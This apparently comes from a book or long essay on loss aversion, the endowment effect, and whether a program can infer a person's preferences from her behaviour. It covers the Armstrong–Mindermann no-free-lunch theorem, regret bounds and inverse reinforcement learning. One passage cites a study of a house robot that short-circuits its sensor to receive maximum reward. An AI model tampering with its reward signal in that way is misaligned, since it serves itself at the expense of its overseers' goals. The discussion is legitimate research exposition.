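If loss aversion explains why people ask high prices for their mugs, people who are more loss averse in other settings should ask higher prices. Researchers usually measure loss aversion elsewhere with gambles that mix gains and losses. Someone who refuses an even chance of winning $15 or losing $10 appears to weigh losses more than one and a half times as heavily as gains.

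According to Charles-Cadogan, Chapman and co-authors (2024) studied large representative samples and found no correlation between the endowment effect and loss aversion in gambles. Random measurement error would weaken a correlation but should not remove it. If the finding holds up, a single λ per person cannot explain both how people value mugs and how they choose between gambles, and a program could not learn a user's λ from her investments and apply it to her possessions.

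The finding has less bearing on whether people are loss averse about mugs at all. A person may hate parting with belongings but care little about losing money, as the Simon Fraser prices suggest of the average student. In Fehr and Goette's study of bicycle messengers, a separate measure of loss aversion did predict behaviour, but both the measure and the behaviour concerned money. One can therefore keep loss aversion as the explanation by giving each person several λs, but each added λ makes the theory easier to fit and harder to refute.

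Caution accounts somewhat better for another finding that Charles-Cadogan reports. A 2002 review by Horowitz and McConnell found that selling prices averaged about seven times buying prices across studies, and such ratios tend to be largest for goods that people don't ordinarily buy and sell. If people value goods and money in proportion to the amount, loss aversion makes this ratio λ squared, so λ = 2 gives 4, and a ratio of 7 requires a λ of about 2.6. But loss aversion doesn't explain why the ratio should be larger for goods without a market. Caution predicts a wide gap when people are unsure what a good is worth to them, as they are bound to be when pricing an unfamiliar one. However, a few very high asking prices can inflate an average ratio, so the figure of 7 may be unreliable.

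People also differ in whether they give more weight to losses or to gains. According to Campos-Mercade and colleagues, Chapman, Snowberg, Wang and Camerer (2024) reviewed seven earlier studies of lottery choice and one new experiment, and found that on average 22 percent of subjects were "gain-seeking", meaning they gave gains more weight than losses of the same size (λ < 1). In the general population, they found that up to 59 percent were gain-seeking. These attitudes were stable over time and correlated with gambling and stock-market investment, so they are unlikely to be just noise.

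### What people expected to have

So far the reference point has been what people own. In Köszegi and Rabin's theory, it is what they expected to have. The two are usually the same, since a student who has just been given a mug tends to expect to take it home. But suppose she was told to expect a swap and now expects to end up with the chocolate. If she keeps the mug, she gets its intrinsic utility of 1, plus 1 for an unexpected mug, minus 2 for the missing chocolate, for a total of 0. If she trades, she gets what she expected, for a total of 1. With β = 2.2, about 90 percent of owners with this expectation would trade, although they hold the same good and have the same λ as before.

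Experimenters can change expectations without changing ownership by using forced exchange. They tell each owner that, with some probability, she will have to swap regardless of her choice. Suppose the probability is one half and an owner has been planning to keep her mug. She then expects to end up with the mug half the time and the chocolate half the time. If she does ask to keep it, those are also her actual odds. Half the time she compares the good she gets with the other one, at a net loss of 1, so keeping scores 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. If she trades, she gets the chocolate for certain and compares it with the mug half the time, so trading also scores 0.5 and she is no longer reluctant to trade.

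The other accounts make different predictions. If the reference point is what she owns, asking to keep the mug scores 1 or 0 with equal probability, an average of 0.5, and trading scores 0. If the only factor is a fixed penalty for choosing to trade, which does not apply when the experimenter forces the swap, keeping still scores 1 and trading scores 0. The table shows the predicted share of owners who choose to trade as the probability of a forced swap rises, with λ = 2 and β = 2.2.

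| Chance of a forced swap | Fixed cost of trading | Losses from what she owns | Losses from what she expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 25% | 10% | 16% | 30% |
| 50% | 10% | 25% | 50% |
| 75% | 10% | 37% | 57% |

Without noise, an owner whose reference point is what she owns would never trade, so any increase in trading would be evidence that expectations set the reference point. With Boltzmann choice, she trades more often as the forced swap becomes likelier, because her decision matters less. A rise in trading from 10 to 20 percent is therefore only weak evidence about expectations. A share above one half would be much stronger evidence, because only the expectations account predicts it here.

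Results from experiments of this kind are mixed. *Randomizing Endowments* (Cerulli-Harms, Goette and Sprenger, 2019) reports a series of experiments with 930 subjects. It found tentative support for the probability of forced exchange influencing people's willingness to trade, but small changes in the design altered the results. A 2014 working paper with the same title had reported results that uniformly rejected the theory's predictions. Campos-Mercade and colleagues list an experiment by Ericson and Fuster (2011) among the early ones that supported a role for expectations, and one by Heffetz and List (2014) among the later ones with weaker or contradictory effects.

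Gain-seeking people could explain some of the disagreement. An owner with λ = 0.5 gives losses half the weight of gains, so she likes swapping when no exchange is forced. The model predicts that 75 percent of such owners trade in that case, and 50 percent when the chance of a forced swap is one half. If a quarter of the subjects have λ = 0.5 and the rest are loss-averse, with λ = 2, trading rises by about 24 percentage points on average, compared with 40 if all of them have λ = 2. A small experiment could easily miss the smaller rise.

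Goette, Graeber and colleagues tested this idea in *Heterogeneity of Gain-Loss Attitudes and Expectations-Based Reference Points* by sorting people by their gain-loss attitudes. They found that the effect of changing expectations differed between the types, both in a first experiment and in an exact replication. Campos-Mercade and colleagues include some of this evidence in their exchange experiment, which had 1,024 subjects, and add a work experiment with another 500 subjects.

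The work experiment is useful here because it involves no exchange. Students at the University of California, San Diego chose how many rows of blurry Greek text to transcribe at various rates of pay. Some rates were fixed, such as $0.20 a row, and others were uncertain with the same average, such as an even chance of $0.10 or $0.30. In the model, a loss-averse person dislikes the uncertain rate because she may be disappointed. A person with λ = 2 works as if the uncertain rate were a fixed $0.15, and a person with λ = 0.5 works as if it were $0.225. Comparing each student's choices across 30 rates gave an estimate of her λ.

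Each student then made two more choices. In both, she had a 50 percent chance of earning $0.20 a row and a 50 percent chance of receiving a payment that did not depend on her work. In one condition this payment was usually nothing (a 45 percent chance of $0 and a 5 percent chance of $20). In the other it was usually $20 (a 5 percent chance of $0 and a 45 percent chance of $20). An extra row adds $0.10 to her average earnings in both conditions, so someone without a gain-loss term, or someone whose reference point is fixed in advance, should do the same amount of work in each.

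If expectations set the reference point, a likely payment of $20 makes low earnings feel like a loss, and a loss-averse person works to reduce that loss. In the model, an extra row is worth $0.14 to a student with λ = 2 when $20 is likely, compared with $0.06 when the likely payment is nothing. For a student with λ = 0.5, an extra row is worth $0.08 when $20 is likely and $0.12 when the likely payment is nothing, so she should do less work when $20 is likely.

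On average, students chose to do about 26 percent more when $20 was likely. Those with a higher estimated λ responded more strongly, as the theory predicts, though the correlation was only 0.18. Reluctance to trade, politeness about a gift and doubts about the worth of a mug can't produce this pattern, because the students had nothing to give back.

The estimates for individual students are rough. Campos-Mercade and colleagues had usable data for 453 of the 500 students, and classified about 71 percent of them as loss averse and 29 percent as gain-seeking. For half of the 453, however, the measure was not statistically distinguishable from equal weights on gains and losses. The theory predicts that gain-seeking people respond to higher expectations in the opposite direction from loss-averse people. They did so in one of the two experiments, but in the other they responded in the same direction,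 only less strongly. Campos-Mercade and colleagues conclude that expectations matter but probably aren't the only influence on behaviour, and they suggest that what people already hold may be another.

The experimenters estimated each person's λ before they changed her expectations, so her later choices could have contradicted the explanation that failed experiments contained too many gain-seekers. Without that test, the explanation could be a convenient excuse for any result that went against the theory.

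Together, the experiments make it likely that a gain-loss term affects some choices. It is less certain how much of the exchange asymmetry this term explains, since the procedure and caution about unfamiliar goods may each account for a good part of it. An ordinary exchange experiment records only one decision per person, to keep or trade, which is far too little data to distinguish these explanations for any individual.

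### From cause to reward

Suppose someone runs the doubling test, the check on β passes, and 1.2 percent of owners trade. This result rules out the fixed cost, but it doesn't distinguish the reward reading from the bias reading, because both predicted 1.2 percent. Their estimates of how much worse off a trade leaves an owner now differ by 2, twice the difference for the cheaper goods.

Even if the fixed cost had turned out to be the better explanation, it would still be unclear whether it belongs in the reward or the planner. It belongs in the reward if holding up a card takes effort or causes embarrassment, and in the planner if the student is failing to act on a preference she would gladly have acted on. The same question applies to caution. A student who keeps a mug because she doesn't know whether she would like the chocolate may be sensibly avoiding a bad swap, or she may be giving far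 too much weight to the worst case.

Some causes make one reading much easier to defend. If owners keep their mugs only because they wrongly believe that the experimenter picked out the better product for them, few people would say the owners want to keep them, and a program could simply tell them the truth. But this conclusion relies on the premise that people want what they would choose without the false belief, and that premise doesn't come from any exchange experiment. Most people accept it readily, but it would be far more controversial to say that people want what they would choose without feelings of loss.

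If dealers learn to trade freely, practice may have corrected a mistake that beginners make when they keep their mugs. But dealers may instead have stopped minding losses that beginners really do mind, just as surgeons stop minding blood. A squeamish person who avoids the sight of blood isn't mistaken about her own discomfort, even though surgeons get over theirs.

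## Why behaviour alone cannot separate bias from reward

Further exchange experiments would help a program predict who trades and when. Suppose the program knew exactly what a person would do in every situation. In 2015 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano asked whether a program with that knowledge and unlimited computing power could work out, even approximately, what the person wants. He called this the "easy goal inference problem" because it assumes away the practical obstacles, and he thought it was still wide open.

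With a perfectly accurate model of a person's behaviour, a program can only imitate her. To make better choices for her than she makes for herself, the program also needs a model of which choices are mistakes. Researchers normally improve a model by making its predictions more accurate, but here the predictions are already perfect. Christiano therefore called the model of a person's errors "the main affair".

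Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) formalised this difficulty in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. Their mathematical results include the general impossibility theorem mentioned earlier.

### Any reward function fits any behaviour

In their setup, the program is given the person's whole policy and how her actions change her situation. They write this observed policy as π̇. Here π denotes behaviour, not Reck and Seibold's welfare parameter.

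A pair of planner and reward function, (*p*, *R*), is compatible with the observed policy if

$$p(R) = \dot{\pi}$$

The program can learn from behaviour only which pairs of planner and reward function are compatible with that behaviour. By the paper's first theorem, for every policy π and every reward function *R* there is a planner *p* with *p*(*R*) = π. To prove this, let *p* be the planner that outputs π for every reward function, including *R*.

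Suppose a woman always keeps whatever she holds. She may love the mug in her hand, or she may much prefer the chocolate. The planner "keep, whatever the reward function" produces her behaviour in both cases, so her behaviour rules out neither preference. It also rules out very few planners, because any planner that can produce the observed policy is compatible with some reward function, by the second half of the theorem. Her behaviour excludes the planner "always trade", but it is consistent with both optimal choice and a planner that always picks the worst option.

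A program that works with probabilities has the same problem. To judge how well a reward function explains the policy, it would calculate

$$P(\dot{\pi} \mid R) = \sum_{p} P(\dot{\pi} \mid R, p)\, P(p)$$

The first factor in the sum is 1 if the pair is compatible and 0 if it isn't. The second, *P*(*p*), is how plausible each planner is before any behaviour is observed, and the designer has to supply it. Armstrong and Mindermann regard this requirement as an instance of David Hume's point that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is without a further premise.

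The proof uses deterministic policies, whereas a tenth of the owners in the mug example trade. It also works for such owners, because a planner can output the same probabilities for every reward function.

### Half of the worst possible regret

A theorem by Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, shows that a program can't avoid having to identify the reward function by choosing a course of action that is fairly good under all the possible ones. They studied agents whose reward signal may be wrong, such as a house robot that short-circuits its sensor in the shower and then observes the maximum reward. If any kind of corruption is possible, the robot can't tell whether the reward for showering or the reward for baking cakes is false. Armstrong and Mindermann's program is in a similar position, since the behaviour it observes may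 be a corrupted version of the behaviour that would serve the person best.

The theorem concerns regret, which is how much less reward a policy earns than the best policy would have earned. Let π now be the program's own policy. Then

$$\max_{R}\ \text{Reg}(\pi, R)\ \geq\ \tfrac{1}{2}\,\max_{\pi',\,R}\ \text{Reg}(\pi', R)$$

Whatever the program does, there is a reward function under which its regret is at least half the largest regret any policy could have under any reward function.

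The proof pairs each reward function *R*, with rewards between 0 and 1, with its mirror image, 1 − *R*. Over *t* steps, the program's totals under *R* and 1 − *R* always add up to *t*. Its two regrets therefore add up to the difference between the best and worst totals it could have earned under *R*, and the larger regret must be at least half that difference. Choosing the *R* for which the difference is greatest gives the bound.

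Suppose the program must decide once whether to swap a woman's mug for chocolate. Under one reward function, leaving the mug is worth 1 and swapping it is worth 0. Under a second, the values are reversed. A program that swaps with probability *q* has a regret of *q* under the first and 1 − *q* under the second. It minimises its worst-case regret by tossing a coin, which gives a regret of one half under either function, even if it has observed her keep her mug a thousand times.

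Even a small set of reward functions can have this property. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence (2022)* gives an example where the true reward is 1 in one of two states and 0 in the other, but the agent doesn't know which state gives the reward. Without discounting, no policy does better in the worst case than alternating between the states, which loses half of the attainable value.

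The bound describes the worst case, which may be very unlikely. Most people would find it far-fetched that a woman who always keeps her mug wants to get rid of it. A program built to treat that possibility as unlikely could do much better on average, but its designer would have to supply the assumption, because both reward functions fit everything she does.

### Three degenerate pairs

Armstrong and Mindermann single out three compatible pairs that anyone can construct directly from a policy. They call these pairs degenerate. For the woman who keeps whatever she holds, the pairs look like this:

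| Pair | Reward for keeping | Reward for trading | How the planner chooses | What the pair implies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent planner, zero reward | 0 | 0 | Keeps, whatever the reward function | Nothing matters to her |
| Greedy planner | 1 | 0 | Takes the highest immediate reward | She wants to keep things, and does |
| Anti-greedy planner | −1 | 0 | Takes the lowest immediate reward | She wants to trade, and never does |

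The greedy pair's reward function gives 1 to whatever action the policy takes and 0 to every other action. The anti-greedy pair reverses both the planner and the reward, so it produces the same policy.

Two of these pairs are absurd descriptions of a person. A program using the indifferent pair would have no reason to do anything for her, and one using the anti-greedy pair would swap her belongings at every opportunity. The greedy pair is harder to dismiss because its reward is a taste for keeping things. The reward reading of the mug example also gave an owner 1 for keeping and 0 for trading when the two goods were equally valuable.

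The greedy pair and the reward reading differ when the goods vary. On the reward reading, she keeps the mug in the earlier case, where the mug is worth 1 and the chocolate 1.4, but only just. If the chocolate is worth 2, the reward for trading is 2 + 2 − 2 = 2, and she trades. The greedy pair's reward for trading is 0 in the first case and 1 in the second, because it reflects only what she does. It doesn't show how close a decision was, and nobody can write it down for a new good without first knowing how she would choose.

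The reward reading is therefore a better model than the greedy pair, but both imply that she was right to keep the mug in the first case and to trade it in the second. A program can't reject the greedy pair on the ground that this conclusion is absurd, because people who accept the reward reading accept it too.

### Why simplicity does not help

Many hypotheses fit any finite set of observations, and scientists choose among them partly by preferring simple ones, a principle known as Occam's razor. One might hope that the simplest compatible pair would also be the sensible one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of an object.

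Start from a program for any compatible pair. One more instruction, "apply the planner to the reward function", gives the policy. A few further instructions turn the policy into a degenerate pair. For the greedy pair, they are "give 1 to the action that the policy takes and 0 to the others" and "attach a planner that takes the action with the highest reward". If all the added instructions have length *c*, then

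$$K(\text{degenerate pair}) \leq K(p, R) + c$$

for every compatible pair (*p*, *R*), including the simplest. So each degenerate pair is either the simplest compatible pair or at most *c* longer than it. The same reasoning applies to a sensible pair and the pair obtained by reversing its planner and its reward. Either takes only a short instruction to produce from the other, so their complexities are close, although they recommend opposite treatment of the person.

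This result depends on the programming language. It would be false in a language in which the single symbol "0" stands for the sensible pair and every other pair takes a million symbols. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such languages by requiring a "reasonable" one, in which the added instructions are at most *c* long for some *c* that seems intuitively small. These instructions are short in ordinary programming languages, because finding the largest of several numbers takes only a simple loop. But there is no generally accepted definition of a reasonable language, so the proof relies on an informal condition.

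Counting running time as well as length does not help either. The greedy pair is slow because computing its rewards means running the policy once for every available action. The paper avoids this problem by assuming that planners can read the reward function's code. The indifferent pair is fast enough without that assumption. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex would exclude all three degenerate pairs, but it would still allow a hybrid that uses the indifferent pair in some states and the greedy pair in others.

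Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that a sensible pair is considerably more complex than the degenerate ones, so that Occam's razor would favour the wrong answer. Their arguments for this are informal. One is that a sensible pair has to specify how strong each bias is. In an anchoring experiment by Ariely and co-authors, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected what they would pay for various goods, apparently more for chocolate than for wine. Human judgements of what counts as rational also vary. Slovic and Tversky found that people disagreed about the rational choice in a well-known decision problem, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that a sensible pair must contain a lot of information that is not in the policy.

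These arguments show that a sensible pair is complex, but not that it is more complex than the policy, since human behaviour is complex too. The shortest program that reproduces a person's behaviour might calculate what she wants and then add her errors, in which case the sensible pair would be about as simple as any pair can be. A defender of the conjecture can answer that the policy doesn't specify which of its regularities are errors. Paying more because of one's social security number is a bias and paying more for better chocolate isn't, but the policy includes both simply as behaviour. If no short procedure can separate biases from preferences, the sensible pair needs extra length to do so. Nobody has found such a procedure, which is weak evidence for the conjecture.

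If the conjecture is false, a strict version of Occam's razor might still pick out the sensible pair, since reversing its planner and its reward normally adds a few symbols. Scientists dismiss needlessly twisted versions of their theories on similar grounds. But which version needs the extra symbols depends on the notation. Control engineers often describe a system as minimising a cost instead of maximising a reward. In their notation, the numbers without an extra minus sign measure what the person avoids, and a program that treated them as her rewards would pursue those things.

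### Moving the gain-loss term costs almost nothing

The choice between the reward reading and the bias reading doesn't depend on the conjecture, because both are sensible pairs. A program for the mug example could have one subroutine that computes what each good is worth, a second that computes the gain-loss term, and a third that turns scores into choices. The reward function uses the first two in the reward reading but only the first in the bias reading, and the planner uses the rest. A full account of someone's tastes might take millions of lines, but both versions would contain the same lines and differ only in whether the reward function or the planner calls the gain-loss subroutine.

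A short addition could convert the shortest program for either reading into a program for the other, even though that shortest program might not have a separate gain-loss subroutine. In the reward reading, an owner's reward for keeping a good equals its intrinsic utility, so a few lines can recover the intrinsic utilities from the reward and put the gain-loss rule into the planner. To convert the bias reading into the reward reading, a few lines can add the gain-loss term to the reward and replace the planner with ordinary Boltzmann choice. Either addition needs little more than the gain-loss rule, which fits in a sentence, so the two complexities differ by at most a small constant, however complicated the person's tastes are.

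Even a small constant can greatly change the probabilities a program assigns. A standard simplicity prior gives an object of complexity *K* (in bits) a weight of 2<sup>−*K*</sup>, so a difference of ten bits makes the simpler reading about a thousand times as probable as the other. In most of science such an advantage matters little in the end, because a false theory makes wrong predictions and the data eventually outweigh the prior. These two readings make the same predictions, so the odds stay at a thousand to one however much data is collected. A designer could reverse those odds by switching to another programming language, which makes them a poor basis for deciding whether to trade away someone's possessions.

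Penalising complexity in only the planner or only the reward function gives a definite answer, but the answer depends on which one is penalised. A designer who wants the simplest reward function will put the gain-loss term in the planner and interpret loss aversion as a bias, while one who wants the simplest planner will put the term in the reward function and interpret loss aversion as part of the reward.

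### Milder ambiguities and more environments

Researchers knew long before this paper that behaviour doesn't determine a unique reward function. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that some of this ambiguity, which they call "representational" unidentifiability, is harmless. An optimal agent with rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 in four states behaves exactly like one with rewards of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1 in any environment. Adding a constant to every reward, or multiplying them all by a positive number, changes only the scale on which reward is measured.

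Another ambiguity comes from potential shaping. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, define it as the change

$$R'(s, a, s') = R(s, a, s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where *s* is the current state, *s′* the next one, γ the discount rate and Φ any function that assigns a number to each state. The agent receives γΦ(*s′*) on entering a state and pays Φ(*s*) on leaving it. These payments cancel along the way, so they never change which policy is optimal.

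Removing a gain-loss term from a reward function changes what it is best for an owner to do, which removing a potential-shaping term never does. The two look similar because a gain-loss term rewards her for acquiring a good and penalises her for giving one up. But shaping adds the same total reward whether she keeps her mug for two steps or swaps it for chocolate and back, since both sequences begin and end with the mug. If the goods are equally valuable, the gain-loss term adds 0 for keeping the mug and −1 for each swap, so no choice of Φ can reproduce it.

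Skalse and colleagues propose treating ambiguity as harmless if all the reward functions that fit the data give the same result in the intended application. By this test, the ambiguity between the two readings is harmless for predicting a woman's choices, but not when a program has to decide whether to make a swap for her.

Observing people in more environments can remove much of the older ambiguity about which reward explains their behaviour. Amin and Singh let the learner design the environments in which it observes an agent. If the learner can choose any rule for how actions lead to new states, it can identify the reward function up to scale and a constant from a few well-chosen experiments. This fails only when the agent's reward is the same everywhere, because any behaviour is then optimal. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) also uses multiple tasks to resolve the ambiguity.

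Similar results hold for noisy choosers. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, assume a form of Boltzmann choice with a known amount of noise. With *n* states and *k* actions, a reward function has *n* × *k* unknown values, but the policy supplies only *n* × (*k* − 1) independent numbers, because the probabilities in each state must add up to 1. That leaves *n* values free, one per state. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) notes that richer data from the same environment can't reduce that number. But Cao and colleagues prove that data from a second environment usually can. If the second environment differs enough from the first in its discount rate or in how actions lead to new states, observing behaviour under the same reward function in both determines that function up to a constant.

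All these results take the planner as given. A program that observes loss-averse owners will arrive at the reward reading if it assumes ordinary Boltzmann choice, and at the bias reading if it assumes that reading's planner. Both inferences are correct given the assumed planner, and more environments would only strengthen each conclusion.

New environments can still rule out particular pairs of planner and reward. If the woman who had always kept her mug sold it for $50, a reward of 1 for keeping it in all circumstances would no longer fit with a greedy planner. But her enlarged policy would fit a new greedy pair, as well as an indifferent and an anti-greedy one. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the program is given her action in every state. Their assumption in effect already covers new environments, because a state can include her whole history.

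### Which planners to allow

A reasonable objection to the first theorem is that it allows a planner nobody believes in, one that outputs "keep" for every reward function. If a person's wants didn't affect her actions, there would be little point in trying to infer those wants. Armstrong and Mindermann don't find the theorem surprising, because it assumes nothing about planners.

Allowing only the standard planners would be too restrictive. According to *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning (2022)*, it is well known that the standard models of behaviour are wrong in most applications. A more moderate restriction would be to require that people become more likely to choose an option when they want it more. This excludes the indifferent and anti-greedy planners and reversed versions of sensible planners, but it allows both readings. Under the bias reading's planner, raising the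 intrinsic utility of the chocolate makes a mug owner more likely to trade, just as raising the reward for trading does under ordinary Boltzmann choice.

If a designer allows only these two readings, the regret bound no longer applies, because neither reward function is the negative of the other. When the goods are equally valuable, a program that leaves the mug alone has no regret on either reading. When the chocolate is worth 1.4, the wrong choice leaves the owner worse off by 0.4 on the bias reading and by 0.2 on the reward reading. Either mistake is much less serious than assuming she wants the opposite of everything she chooses. For a designer who is confident that one of the two readings is right, the danger is therefore smaller than the no-free-lunch theorem suggests. The two readings still can't be told apart from behaviour, and showing this doesn't require the theorem.

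*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) compares inverse reinforcement learning with a branch of econometrics that also infers preferences from sequences of choices. Both fields assume that people choose rationally, but even under that assumption, several reward functions fit the same behaviour. In one of the paper's examples, Gillingham and co-authors studied Denmark's very high tax on new cars and concluded that taxing cars less and petrol more could raise more revenue, cut carbon dioxide emissions and make most Danes better off.

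Suppose that part of people's reluctance to replace their cars in such a study came from loss aversion. The forecasts of revenue and emissions depend only on what people do, so they would be the same whether loss aversion was treated as reward or as bias. Only the estimate of how many Danes would be better off could change.

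## What algorithms that allow for bias can recover

Standard inverse reinforcement learning assumes a simple planner such as Boltzmann choice, so it treats any regular pattern in a person's choices as something she wants. Some algorithms can instead attribute part of the pattern to bias. The designer may specify the form of the bias and have the algorithm estimate its strength, or the algorithm may learn the whole planner from data. Both approaches can recover a lot about a loss-averse person, including a good estimate of λ, the weight she gives losses relative to gains. Someone still has to specify whether the extra weight on losses is part of what she wants or a bias.

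### Assuming the form of the bias

Owain Evans, Andreas Stuhlmüller and Noah Goodman specified the biases in advance in a 2016 paper, *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*. They used Bayesian inference, which gives every hypothesis a starting probability and updates it as data come in, and they applied it to a person's preferences and biases together. If *R* is her reward function, *b* describes her biases and *D* is the record of her choices, then

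$$P(R, b \mid D) \propto P(D \mid R, b)\, P(R, b)$$

The program calculates the first factor on the right by simulating someone with reward function *R* and biases *b* and checking how likely she would be to make the observed choices. "Ignorant" refers to false beliefs, and "inconsistent" to hyperbolic discounting, in which the weight of a future reward falls with delay, steeply at first and then more slowly, so that people abandon plans they made earlier.

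In an example from Skalse and Abate (2025), *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, buying a gym membership has a reward of −1, exercising at the next step has a reward of −16, and enjoying the results at the step after that has a reward of 30. Someone who weights a reward *t* steps away by 1/(1 + *t*) values the whole plan at −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1. Once she has the membership, she values exercising at −16 + 30/2 = −1, so she goes home instead. She therefore buys a membership she never uses, unless she foresees her change of mind, in which case she doesn't buy one.

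A program restricted to Boltzmann choice and ordinary discounting can explain the unused membership only as a slip or as a fondness for memberships. Joint inference adds the possibility that she wants to be fit and discounts hyperbolically. This explanation becomes more probable if she also pays for language courses and piano lessons she never attends.

The same approach works for λ. Suppose, as in the mug example, that gains have weight 1 and losses have weight λ, while *m* and *c* are the intrinsic utilities of the mug and the chocolate. Let *A* be the log odds that a mug owner keeps the mug, *B* the log odds that a chocolate owner keeps the chocolate, and *C* the log odds that someone who owns neither picks the mug. Boltzmann choice gives

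$$A = \beta[(1+\lambda)m - 2c], \qquad B = \beta[(1+\lambda)c - 2m], \qquad C = 2\beta(m - c)$$

and therefore

$$\lambda = \frac{2(A - B)}{C} - 3$$

If the mug is worth 1, the chocolate 1.4, λ is 2 and β is 2.2, the three log odds are 0.44, 4.84 and −1.76, and the formula returns the correct λ of 2. The program doesn't need β, *m* or *c* as inputs, but the goods must clearly differ in value. Knetsch's figures would give a meaningless λ of about −4, because his students liked the two goods almost equally and the formula would therefore divide one small, noisy number by another.

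With enough data of the right kind, a program can estimate λ to any precision. But the log odds depend only on total scores, which are the same on the reward reading and the bias reading, so the data cannot distinguish the two. The designer chooses between them in advance by including λ either in *b*, which makes loss aversion a bias, or among the parameters of *R*, which makes it part of what the person wants. The estimate of λ is the same either way, but the program's predictions about her welfare differ. If a mug owner's mug is swapped for the chocolate, the program calculates that she will be 0.4 better off if λ is in *b* and 0.2 worse off if it is in *R*.

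A bias can even make a person's preferences easier to infer. Adding the first two equations gives *A* + *B* = β(λ − 1)(*m* + *c*). If λ = 1, this sum is zero, and her choices reveal only the difference in value between the two goods, measured in units of β. If λ is known to be 2, her choices also reveal how large that difference is relative to the total, so a program can work out that the chocolate is worth 1.4 times as much to her as the mug. In a related finding, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) showed that a program that is given the type of irrationality can sometimes infer rewards better from an irrational expert than from an optimal one, according to *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022). This benefit depends on the program having the right model of the bias.

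### Loss aversion inside the learning rule

Ratliff and Mazumdar (2019), in *Inverse Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, built a method around prospect theory itself. They model a person as a Q-learner. Q-learning is a standard reinforcement learning method in which the agent keeps an estimate *Q* of each action's value and corrects it after every outcome. The correction depends on the temporal difference,

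$$y = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a') - Q(s, a)$$

which is the amount by which the outcome beat the agent's current estimate. Ordinary Q-learning changes the estimate in proportion to *y*. Ratliff and Mazumdar first put *y* through a value function taken from prospect theory. With the reference point at zero, as in their experiments, this function is

$$v(y) = \begin{cases} k_+\, y^{\zeta_+} & \text{if } y > 0 \\ -k_-\,(-y)^{\zeta_-} & \text{if } y \le 0 \end{cases}$$

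The exponents ζ control attitudes to risk. When both are 1, the ratio *k*₋/*k*₊ is λ. In this model, a loss is an outcome worse than the agent had come to expect, which is close to Köszegi and Rabin's idea that expectations set the reference point.

The agent's estimate settles at the level where *v*(*y*) averages zero. For the earlier gamble on winning 3 or losing 2, with nothing afterwards and losses counting double, the estimate *q* satisfies 3 − *q* = 2(*q* + 2), so *q* is about −0.33. The agent therefore prefers a certain 0.2 to the gamble, although the gamble is worth 0.5 on average. Multiplying *k*₊ and *k*₋ by the same number leaves the estimate unchanged, so their ratio can be inferred from behaviour but their separate sizes cannot.

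In the experiments, Ratliff and Mazumdar fixed the rewards, the discount rate (0.95), β (4) and the reference point, and estimated only the *k*s and ζs. "Inverse" in the title therefore refers to inferring how an agent responds to known rewards. The asymmetry between gains and losses is in the learning rule, which is part of the planner. A program that took the supplied rewards to be the person's interests would be treating her loss aversion as a bias, and would accept the gamble for her. If it instead adopted her fitted valuations as its goal, it would treat her caution as something she wants and decline. The estimate of λ is the same in both cases. Ratliff and Mazumdar wanted to predict people's behaviour and design incentives, and prediction did not require them to choose between these two readings.

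They tested the method on simulated agents that moved around a grid, collecting small rewards and penalties on the way to a square worth +1 or −1. The program received 1,000 paths from each agent. The most likely path under the fitted policy always matched the most likely path under the agent's true policy, and the average distance between the two policies' action probabilities was 0.01 to 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1.

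A close match of this kind is weak evidence that the program has found the right λ. In an earlier version of the work under the same title, Ratliff and Mazumdar (2017) fitted an exponential value function, which has a single parameter and no separate weights for gains and losses, to data from an agent whose *k*₋ was twice its *k*₊. The fit was worse, with a distance of 0.054 compared with 0.015 for the prospect-theory function, but the exponential function still reproduced the agent's most likely path.

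The 2017 version also includes a more realistic example, in which simulated passengers in Washington, D.C. either take a ride at the current price or wait for the price to change. The prices and travel times come from real data. Ratliff and Mazumdar set both exponents to 1, varied *k*₋/*k*₊, and found that more loss-averse passengers were more likely to take the ride. Suppose a ride-booking app has estimated a passenger's λ correctly, and waiting would be better for her on average according to the supplied rewards. The app still has to choose between waiting and sparing her the risk of a disappointing price.

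The model describes a dislike of disappointing outcomes in uncertain situations, not a reluctance to part with things, and this limitation matters more for mugs than for rides. When the outcome of an action is certain, the estimate can settle only where *y* is zero. If trading always brings a chocolate bar worth 1, the estimates for trading and for keeping a mug worth 1 both settle at exactly 1, so half of the owners would trade, however large *k*₋ is. To reproduce Knetsch's result, a designer would have to add to the rewards a penalty for giving things up, or give the planner a second reference point based on ownership, which is again a choice between the reward reading and the bias reading.

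### Learning the planner from data

Designers rarely know which biases a person has, so Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tried to learn the planner itself in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*. Their planner is a neural network that takes a map of an environment and a reward function and outputs a probability for each action. It has the rough structure of a planning algorithm, but training fills in the details. The program can adjust either the network or the rewards in small steps that bring the predicted actions closer to the observed ones.

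Because of the no-free-lunch theorem, Shah and colleagues knew that this could not work without further assumptions. They assumed that a person plans in the same way in similar environments, and they combined this with one of two other assumptions, each of which leads to its own algorithm:

- **Algorithm 1** assumes that the program knows the person's rewards in some tasks. It trains the planner on those tasks, then holds the planner fixed and searches for the rewards that best explain her behaviour in the remaining tasks.
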